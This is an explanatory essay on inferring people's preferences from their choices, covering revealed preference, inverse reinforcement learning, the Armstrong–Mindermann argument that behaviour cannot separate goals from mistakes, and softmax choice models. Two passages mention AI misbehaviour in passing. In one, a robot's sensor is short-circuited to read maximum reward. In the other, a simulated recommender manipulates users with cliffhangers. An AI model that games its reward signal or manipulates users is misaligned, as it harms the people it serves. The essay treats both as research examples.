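# Learning what people want from their behaviour with few built-in assumptions

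## What choices can and cannot say about preferences

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to judge whether a new tax leaves people better off. Computer scientists use it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Shops and social media companies use a rough form of it when they rank items by what a customer picked before. The observer sees only behaviour, and so has to assume something about how preferences lead to actions. How much to assume has long been disputed. Strong assumptions give definite answers that may be wrong, while weak ones leave many answers possible.

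### Revealed preference

Before the twentieth century, economists mostly explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, which nobody could measure. The modern theory starts with the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to "start anew" and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Economists would instead define preference through choice and make no claims about anyone's mind.

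Samuelson's proposal requires choices to be consistent in the sense of the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person is willing to take x from a menu that also contains y, then whenever she is willing to take y from a menu containing both, she must also be willing to take x. The philosopher Daniel Hausman sets out the consequences in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Let x R y mean that she is willing to take x from some menu containing y. Suppose x R y and y R z, and she is offered all three. If she is willing to take z, the axiom requires that she also be willing to take y, and if she is willing to take y, she must be willing to take x. She is therefore willing to take x whatever else she would take, so x R z. Since she takes something from every pair, R ranks all the options, and she takes whatever ranks highest on any menu. She acts as if she were maximising a utility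 function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options she prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters.

Nobody observes a shopper choosing from every possible menu, only a finite list of purchases. The central result for such a list is a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Suppose that in the first week apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for 9, when one apple and four loaves would have cost her 6. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four loaves for 9, when her first basket would have cost 6. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for less. If she prefers more to less, her choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which is impossible under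 any utility function.

Afriat's theorem covers cycles of any length. Purchases without such a cycle fit some continuous, increasing utility function, and purchases with one fit none. The test is a set of inequalities. Give each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the worth to the shopper of one more unit of money, and require for every pair of purchases that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at the prices of purchase t).

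For the apples and loaves, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

### From baskets to sequences of decisions

Driving to work or saving for old age takes many decisions, each of which changes what is possible later. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Reward function" is the machine-learning name for utility: a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. A policy is a full description of what someone does, or how likely she is to do it, in each state. The value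 of a policy π from state s is the discounted reward it brings on average,

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

and a perfectly rational person follows a policy with the highest value.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses planning by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to something new, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Engineers want a robot to perform tasks such as cleaning a table, where no one can write down the reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, safety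 and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. In both fields, many reward functions produce the same behaviour. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so no decision changes. The reward function therefore lacks identification, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one answer.

To get from behaviour back to reward the observer needs a behavioural model, the assumed link from a person's reward function to her policy, biases included. She may be a perfect maximiser, or she may follow the popular model called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options likelier without making them certain. The observer also needs a prior, meaning what he assumes about the reward function, or about the behavioural model itself, before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule combines them:

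P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward).

The behavioural model supplies the first factor on the right and the prior supplies the second.

### Five places where assumptions enter

An observer who infers a person's preferences from her choices, and then acts on them for her sake, must make assumptions about which options she saw, what she believed, how she chooses, which reward functions are possible, and whether getting what she chooses is good for her.

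Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use an example about peanuts to show that what an observer should infer from a choice depends on which options the person had. A supermarket stocks an expensive packet with flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull packet that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. Suppose the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer flashy wrapping or good value, and his model assumes that people who see both packets buy the kind they prefer nine times in ten. If he thinks she saw both, he now puts the chance that she prefers flashy wrapping at 90 percent. If he knows she saw only the flashy one, he should stay at 50 percent, because she would have bought it whichever she prefers.

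Beliefs matter in much the same way. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, although his real options include eloping with her. Hausman points out that if choice defines preference, Romeo prefers death to eloping. A defender of Samuelson's programme can answer that economists use "preference" as a technical term for the relation R, which need not match the everyday word. Hausman replies that economists do not keep to this technical use. When Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain the rise by citing investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, but a higher return is not an option anyone can choose directly. Hausman's reply seems right for any use of preferences that goes beyond summarising past choices, such as predicting what people will do once they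 learn something new.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) examines how people choose, using the example of an imagined "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders larger bags, then more of them, and he eats far more than he wants to. Each order correctly predicted what he would eat. Psychologists distinguish what people choose in a "hot" state, with the bag open in front of them, from what they want in a "cool" state, and the pantry's records come from the hot state.

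Their real-world case is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued these posts as much as those by friends of their own race. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. People accept friends more deliberately than they scroll, which may explain the difference, but comparing two different products provides only indirect evidence for this. A laboratory experiment adds some support, because time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

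The choice of which reward functions to allow matters because a sensible person can break the weak axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. An observer who assigns rewards only to "apple" and "nothing" must call her inconsistent. If the reward can also depend on what else is in the basket, her choices are consistent with a dislike of taking the last piece. But if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" always count as different things, no pattern of choice can be inconsistent and the axiom no longer tests anything, so someone has to decide which differences a person may reasonably care about.

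Training current chatbots involves the same decision. Developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to fit a model that gives each answer a single score. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert traces the practice to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives a utility function from a few axioms about preference. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the people doing the judging. Their preferences drift while they work, shift with the framing of the question, and concern several qualities at once, which the model reduces to one score.

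That leaves the step from choosing something to being better off with it. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who always splits a prize fairly with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier still if someone else imposed the selfish split and left him guiltless. Asking him whether he would like to hand over the decision does not help, because handing it over makes him responsible again. Bernheim puts a version of this into a formula. Let the man's well-being from taking option x be

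f(x) − α [G − g(x)],

where g(x) is how virtuous x is, G is the virtue of the best option on the menu, α is the weight of guilt, and f(x) is everything else he gets out of x. If α is very large he always takes the most virtuous option. The guilt term is then zero, and his well-being is simply f(x). His choices satisfy every consistency axiom and depend on g alone, while his well-being depends on f alone. One could watch him for a lifetime and learn nothing about f.

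Guilt is an extreme case, but people also choose out of concern for others or loyalty to a tradition, and such choices are poor guides to the chooser's own welfare. Anyone acting on people's behalf therefore faces a dilemma. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue that it arises because people make mistakes and also differ from one another. Deferring to their choices leaves the mistakes uncorrected. Nudging everyone towards one option corrects some mistakes, but assumes that this option is better for everyone.

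### Why assume little, and why not nothing

A wrong assumption does more harm than a missing one because it makes the observer confident. If the shopper in the peanut example makes ten identical trips and never notices the dull packet, each purchase multiplies the mistaken observer's odds that she likes flashy wrapping by nine. After ten trips, he puts those odds at about 3.5 billion to one, though he has learned nothing more about what she likes. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally that more data improves the prediction of behaviour without clarifying the mental state behind it. The observer's problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the person really chooses. Its effects vary a good deal. Freedman and colleagues proved that some errors about the options do no harm on average, but in the worst case they describe, a robot infers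 the opposite of what it should.

Choices cannot reveal what someone wants unless the observer makes some assumptions. The shopper's purchases of apples and loaves contradicted utility maximisation only because she was assumed to want more rather than less. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function fits her purchases perfectly, as it fits any set of purchases, because someone indifferent to everything could buy anything. Bernheim calls identification "plainly hopeless" without restrictions on what well-being may depend on, and adds that the restrictions strong enough to be useful are hard to justify. Theorems about IRL similarly show that telling goals from mistakes requires further assumptions. In the same way, a submarine's sonar cannot convert the time an echo takes to return into a distance without a value for the speed of sound in water.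 Physics provides that value, but there is no agreed equivalent for human choice.

### The diner and the dessert trolley

A woman eats at the same restaurant on 20 evenings. On 10 of them, a waiter brings a dessert trolley to her table after the main course, and she takes a dessert on 7. On the other 10, she can order dessert only before the meal, and she does so on 2. Suppose these rates of 70 and 20 percent would hold however long she kept coming. What can we infer from them about what she wants?

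In both settings she sometimes takes dessert and sometimes goes without, so under Samuelson's approach each option is revealed to be at least as good as the other. She satisfies the weak axiom and counts as indifferent. But indifference does not explain why the trolley more than triples how often she takes dessert. Perfect rationality with a firm preference does not explain it either, at least if every evening is alike, because a maximiser with one best action would take it every time. Either something varies that the observer cannot see, such as her appetite, or her choices are partly random.

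Perhaps she wants dessert, but when she orders early she cannot yet tell how hungry she will be. Or she may want to go without dessert but give in when she sees the trolley. The written menu may make the desserts sound worse than they are, or she may find it awkward to send a waiter away. All of these explanations fit the 7 and the 2, but they have different implications for what a restaurant that cared about her should do with the trolley.

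Some researchers would treat the diner as nearly rational and infer what she wants from how often she makes each choice. Others would build temptation or some other bias into the behavioural model, or try to learn her biases from data. A more cautious group would report every reward function that fits her choices without committing to one, and another would collect better evidence, for example by asking whether she would like the trolley kept away. When someone has written down an objective, inverse reward design treats it as further evidence of what that person wanted. Critics of inferring preferences from behaviour answer that behaviour alone can never show on which evenings she chose wrongly, and welfare economists disagree about who, other than the diner, may judge that a choice was a mistake.

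## The argument that behaviour alone never separates goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that many explanations would still fit the diner if the restaurant had a complete record instead of only 20 evenings. They suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is all that behaviour could ever reveal, and prove that every reward function still fits. They also argue, though less securely, that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation does not work here.

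### A person as a pair

Their setting is a Markov decision process with the reward function taken out. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy π names one definite action for each state. The behavioural model p, which they call a planner, takes in any reward function R and returns a policy. All of a person's skill, bias and weakness of will goes into p. A person is then a pair (p, R), and the pair is compatible with the observed policy if

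p(R) = π.

Although the diner takes dessert on only some evenings, she fits if each of the 20 evenings counts as a separate state. Her policy is then a list of 20 definite actions, with dessert on nine evenings and none on the other 11.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some behavioural model p satisfies p(R) = π (Theorem 1). The proof is to choose the p that returns π for every reward function, including R. So the diner may want dessert every evening, never, or only on Tuesdays, and for each of these wishes some model maps it to the 20 things she did.

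Bayes' rule runs into the same gap. To find how probable her behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to add up over behavioural models,

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and the sum has no value until he supplies P(p), his prior over models. Suppose there are finitely many reward functions and policies, and he tries to be neutral by giving every conceivable model the same weight. For any R, equal shares of the models then lead to each policy. P(π | R) is the same number for every R, and he ends with exactly the beliefs about her wishes that he started with.

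Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the is-ought problem, the philosopher David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought". The parallel is a little loose, because what a person wants is arguably a fact about them. It becomes closer once someone uses the reward function to decide which of that person's actions to correct.

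Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, and other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Confusion between goals and mistakes remains however many environments the observer sees, because some p produces whatever the person does in all of them.

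### The cost of not knowing

An observer who cannot find out what the diner wants might still hope for a course of action that is safe whatever she wants. The usual yardstick is regret, the value lost by not acting on her true reward function. If a helper follows policy σ, and V(σ, R) is its value under R, then

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R),

where V*(R) is the highest value that any policy reaches under R. The bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use is

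max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)).

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing he could possibly have done.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), where the learner is a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, which then reads maximum reward. If any reading may be wrong in any way, the robot cannot rule out that the shower really is the best place to be and that the rewards for baking cakes are the faulty ones. Irrational behaviour similarly gives a distorted report of what a rational person with the same goals would do.

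The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. (What follows uses −R; Everitt and colleagues, whose rewards run from 0 to 1, use 1 − R.) Under R, the helper's regret is the highest attainable value minus V(σ, R). Under −R every value changes sign, so the best he could have done is minus the lowest value under R, and his regret is V(σ, R) minus that lowest value. Add the two and V(σ, R) cancels:

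Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = highest value under R − lowest value under R.

The right-hand side does not depend on what the helper does, so at least one of the two regrets is half of it or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between highest and lowest gives the bound.

Suppose the restaurateur has to decide on each of the next 20 evenings whether to bring the diner a dessert, and each evening is worth +1 to her if he decides correctly and −1 if he doesn't. Getting every evening wrong gives −20 when 20 was possible, a regret of 40. Tossing a coin each evening gives 0 on average, an expected regret of 20, and no other plan guarantees a lower expected regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result for a choice between two states when the true reward may favour either. No strategy does better than alternating between them, which loses half of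 the attainable value.

The bound assumes complete ignorance of how people choose, so anyone who knows even a little about that can do better. In the published reviews of a draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer saw little new in the bound beyond Everitt's theorem and recommended emphasising simplicity instead.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit infinitely many rules, including one that continues with 1,003. People dismiss that rule because "add two each time" is much shorter. Kolmogorov complexity formalises this idea by defining the complexity K(x) of an object x as the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a given programming language. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program length. One might expect this prior to favour a sensible account of the diner, such as that she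 would rather skip dessert but gives in when she sees it, over a bizarre one.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer by building three bizarre alternatives that are very short. They call these pairs degenerate.

- The indifferent model ignores its input and always returns π. It goes with the reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy model takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It goes with a reward function, written R_π, that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does in each state and 0 to everything else.
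- The anti-greedy model takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and goes with −R_π.

All three return π. The last does so because, in any state, the action with the lowest value of −R_π is the one with the highest value of R_π, which is the action the person took. In the diner's case, the three imply quite different advice for a restaurateur who wants to help her.

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
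|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent model, zero reward | Nothing at all | She follows a fixed list of 20 actions | Nothing, since no outcome matters to her |
| Greedy model, R_π | On each evening, exactly what she did | She takes the best action | Nothing, since she already has the best outcome |
| Anti-greedy model, −R_π | On each evening, the opposite of what she did | She takes the worst action | Reversing all 20 decisions |

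These pairs are short because each can be built from any compatible pair, sensible or not, with little extra code. A program that outputs p and R needs only a small addition to apply p to R, which gives π. Another small addition turns π into the indifferent model or into R_π, and a greedy search over actions is a loop of a few lines. Whether these additions are small depends on the programming language, so the proof requires the language to be c-reasonable. This means that turning a compatible pair into any of the three degenerate ones, or flipping the signs of both its parts, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits.

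Proposition 7 follows at once. Let (p, R) be the simplest of all the pairs compatible with π. In a c-reasonable language,

K(indifferent model, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three therefore lie within c bits of the minimum.

Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair itself. For any model p, let −p be the model that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair with both signs flipped fits the behaviour just as well. Flipping adds at most c bits, and so does flipping back, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c. Suppose the sensible account is that a diner wants to go without dessert but gives in when the trolley is beside her. The flipped account is that she wants dessert but tends to act against that wish, less so when the trolley is beside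 her, and a restaurateur who believed this would send the trolley to her every night to help her get what she wants.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

A degenerate pair can be within c bits of the shortest pair and still be much less probable. If c is 10, the simplest pair may be 1,024 times as probable as a degenerate one under a simplicity prior, and more data can't change those odds, because compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour. Likewise, if the two minus signs add five bits, the flipped pair gets only 1/32 of the original's weight. So if the sensible pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity might find it. A NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint that the draft's constant could be large, and that the draft assumed without justification that the sensible pair carries much information beyond the policy. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer to raise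 the paper's score.

The final version presents the missing step as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the complexity of a sensible pair is not close to the minimum. "Sensible" here means in line with human judgements about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann do not formally define the term, and remark that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

Their reasons for the conjecture are qualitative. A sensible pair has to include the size of each bias in every situation. In one well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include that difference and countless others like it, all of which the degenerate pairs leave out.

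People also judge rationality differently, so choosing one set of judgements requires information that the policy does not contain. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. The paper's last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour and have not found one, which it calls indicative but not a proof.

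A critic can accept all of this and still doubt the conjecture. The sensible pair's complexity doesn't count against it if the policy is just as complicated, and a human policy is enormous because it covers every situation a person could meet. Perhaps the shortest way to write down the policy is to write down what the person wants and how she decides, then run the result. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, since it would consist of the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions. The argument may also prove too much. One could explain the whole history of the universe by empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists every event. This explanation has the same form as the indifferent model, yet few people conclude from it that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

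The comparison with physics is not quite fair. Physicists mainly want to predict, and they could do that fully with unlimited data and computing power. An observer who knows the diner's full policy can already predict her perfectly, but still has to divide the policy into goals and mistakes. A more direct reply is that a sensible pair yields both the policy and a verdict on how far each action fell short, whereas a degenerate pair yields little besides the policy. The sensible pair must therefore be more complex, just as a compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into a single picture. This reply works only if there is no simple way to compute the verdicts from the policy. Nobody has found such a way or proved that none exists.

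Conjecture 9 remains open until someone settles that. Even if the critic is right about length, the shortest program for a human policy might resemble a working brain, with many interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which of them to call goals.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the result as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), where the entropy H measures the observer's uncertainty. Because the pair (R, p) fixes the policy π, H(R, p) equals H(π) plus the uncertainty about the pair that remains once the policy is known. By Theorem 1, an open-minded observer always has some remaining uncertainty, so the inequality holds. However, it concerns the observer's average uncertainty, whereas Conjecture 9 concerns the length of one particular pair.

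Which pair is simplest also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible pair is the simplest of all in a language where the single symbol 0 stands for it. But whoever designed such a language would have to know the sensible pair beforehand, so the result would still depend on human judgement. How to define a reasonable language is an old open problem.

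Changing the measure of simplicity helps only to a limited extent. A measure that also counts running time might exclude the greedy pair, which is slow because it consults the policy once for every available action, but it would not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can still meet this requirement by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. In a note to Armstrong's forum post restating the argument, the researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah thinks it only suggests that the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models would also fail.

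### More behaviour, or a look inside

Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows a person's whole policy, which no real observer does. This assumption makes the result stronger, because it means that more data would not separate goals from mistakes. The result also covers conversation. If the restaurateur asks the diner whether she would like the trolley kept away and she says yes, her answer is one more action, and it fits a behavioural model in which she says yes only to be polite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result among its reasons for learning from people's feedback instead of from demonstrations. But picking the better of two answers is also an action, so the theorem applies to feedback too. Any advantage of feedback over demonstrations must come from assumptions that are easier to believe about feedback.

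The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty earlier, without the theorems, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power, and has to find only a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open. More accurate predictions are not enough, because even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", so that it can identify which parts of her behaviour to discard.

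The ambiguity is harmless when copying the person is good enough. A machine that maximises R_π, the reward for whatever the person did, copies her, which is fine for driving from one place to another if she drives well. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. Christiano agrees about narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, but doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company.

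A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong illustrates the difference between predicting people and serving them. Each day, a recommender picked one of 1,000 videos for each of 150 simulated users, who responded both to what they enjoyed and to tricks such as cliffhangers. One recommender knew everything about the users and tried to get them to watch videos to the end, which they did about 77 percent of the time. Their average reward was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. Another recommender with the same knowledge chose the videos users would most enjoy. Users finished 46 percent of these videos, and their average reward was about +3. The exact figures depend on values Gorman and Armstrong chose for the simulation.

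If behaviour is not enough, one might look at what produces it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his manner that he has the tens. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

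Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first version's goal seems plainly to be money and the second's to be Bob, even though they act alike. This reading assumes that an agent's internal quantities mean what they appear to mean and reveal its goal. A program's variable names suggest what its quantities mean. Brains have no such names, although *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could partly supply them.

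Even knowing an agent's full program can be insufficient to determine what it values. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button until the next flip, and so on. The agent may value pressing the first button and be overridden by the switch, or value pressing the second and be able to do so only after the switch is flipped, or the switch may change what it values. The program is only a few lines long, and nothing in it shows which interpretation is correct.

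### How people manage it

People nevertheless read one another's goals all the time, and mostly agree about them. Alice's friends would soon learn what she wanted by watching how she responds to Bob's flirting, or how she plays after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. *Figuring out what Alice wants* adds that an Alice who loves Bob could behave in every situation exactly like one who loves money. We dismiss that possibility because such an Alice does not fit our idea of a human being. Inferring preferences is therefore "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and a machine could borrow the assumptions people already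 make.

A commenter on that post objected that how people interpret one another is as hidden as what they want, and so is no easier to infer from behaviour. Armstrong agreed, but thought it could be done with evidence about what goes on inside the brain. The commenter doubted that neuroscience could make this possible within ten years. The commenter seems right that the inference is no easier from behaviour alone, because Theorem 1 also applies to people's theories of each other's goals.

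The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice, citing a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. He argues that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but recalls playing chess against a young daughter, trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. The moves alone do not distinguish the two cases. An observer also has to know that Kasparov was playing for prize money and that fathers sometimes try to let their children win.

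Language models have absorbed a lot of this knowledge from human writing. Armstrong asked GPT-3, an early language model, whether Kasparov, having made a weak move, really wanted to win. It answered yes when the opponent was Deep Blue, but when the opponent was a young daughter he wanted to encourage, it answered that her enjoyment probably mattered more to him. A reader who repeated the test got the same results from a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, while the original version gave various unhelpful replies. The test used only a handful of prompts, but the results fit the theorem, because people's judgements had entered the model through both the text and the feedback. Armstrong cautions that a model may use the word "flourishing" well in text without connecting it to the right things in the world.

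Nobody knows how many normative assumptions an observer needs. In a discussion under Armstrong's post, a commenter describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich. Under the anti-rational interpretation, the commenter wanted to be stabbed. The commenter argues that a single labelled example rules this out, and that a modest collection of them might be enough to rule out the rest. Armstrong replies that any particular interpretation is easy to exclude, but that very many others are also simpler than the sensible one, and excluding them all amounts to writing the sensible one by hand. Neither had tested this. Both accept that the labels have to come from human judgement, and Gorman and Armstrong also conclude that learning what people want requires at least some labelled examples.

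Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about p and R will be enough to learn the rest from data. They point to early work that learns the behavioural model from data, starting from the assumption that the person is rational apart from random noise. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning makes that assumption throughout.

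## The case for assuming people are nearly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that any model of behaviour is possible, so it no longer applies if an observer settles on one model beforehand. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. This assumption makes inferring preferences an ordinary statistical problem. Computers can then fit a reward function to millions of choices, and anyone can test it by predicting choices left out of the fit.

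### From noisy utility to a choice rule

Suppose option i is worth vᵢ to a person on average, and each time she chooses, something the observer can't see, such as her mood, adds a random amount εᵢ. She takes the option with the largest total, vᵢ + εᵢ. Economists usually assume that the εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works out what this implies for her choices.

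Write wᵢ for exp(vᵢ). The chance that option i's total is at most x is then exp(−wᵢ e^(−x)). Differentiating this for option k gives the probability density of its total at x. Multiplying that density by the chance that every other total is lower gives

wₖ e^(−x) exp(−W e^(−x)),

where W is the sum of all the w's. Integrating over x gives the chance that option k comes out on top:

P(k) = wₖ / W = exp(vₖ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ).

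Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax rule, and economists call it multinomial logit. If the noise is σ times as large, each v becomes v/σ. With only two options, A and B, and σ = 1, the rule reduces to

log [P(A) / P(B)] = v(A) − v(B),

so the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in utility. Someone who always takes A reveals only that she likes it at least as much as B. Someone who takes it 73 percent of the time reveals that she likes it more by 1, measured in units of the noise. Inconsistency therefore helps the observer, because it shows how strong a preference is as well as which way it points.

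Assuming independent draws can lead to poor predictions when some options are identical. Suppose the diner is indifferent between a slice of tart and no dessert, and so takes the tart half the time. If the waiter adds a second, identical slice to the trolley, the softmax rule predicts that she will eat tart two times in three, because the extra slice brings an extra draw. Half the time would be a more sensible prediction, since nothing about her has changed.

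### One model in three fields

When choices affect the future, the observer replaces vᵢ with Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

V(s) is the average of the best total available in state s when the noise is centred on zero. It has this simple form because the largest of several Gumbel totals also follows a Gumbel distribution. This is the dynamic discrete choice model of economics. Rawat and Rust concede that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive. It is appealing because it yields these formulas, whereas normally distributed noise would require heavy computation at every step.

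Computer scientists reached the same formula from another direction. In maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the observer starts with averages from the demonstrations, such as how many miles of motorway drivers cover per trip. Many policies match these averages. He picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, because it adds the least to what the data require. At a single decision this amounts to choosing probabilities q(a) to maximise

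Σₐ q(a) Q(a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a).

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative at the maximum, Q(a) − log q(a) − 1, has the same value for every action. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is softmax again. Kang proves that both models turn a given reward function into the same policy when the noise and the entropy are on matching scales, so we can't distinguish the models from records of what people did.

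They nevertheless explain differently why the diner declined dessert on three of her ten evenings with the trolley. In the economists' version, she always takes the best option given her mood, so she was right to decline each time. As Rawat and Rust describe it, an early method called Bayesian IRL treats such departures as errors. It also computes Q as though the person will make no errors later on, which gives slightly different numbers. A restaurant that wanted to help her would need to know whether she had made a mistake or was full. Rawat and Rust also doubt that anyone cares about entropy for its own sake. One answer is that entropy represents the effort of finding out about the options, but the economists who worked this out did so only for one-off decisions.

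The two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which lies behind the scores that developers use to train chatbots. They fit the network that produces these scores, called a reward model, by minimising

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

over all the comparisons, where r is an answer's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and recommends the model for its simple loss function rather than for capturing everything that makes people's preferences vary.

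The statistical theory is also encouraging. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights, so far as behaviour reveals them, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their bound on the error in imitating people also shrinks as 1/n, whereas earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n. When the model is wrong, these results apply to the best-fitting reward function, which may not be the true one.

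### A test on the world's roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the Google Maps application, the largest trial of the approach. Google's engineers treated each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gave them about 200 million states. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to the 110 million trips and tested it on later trips.

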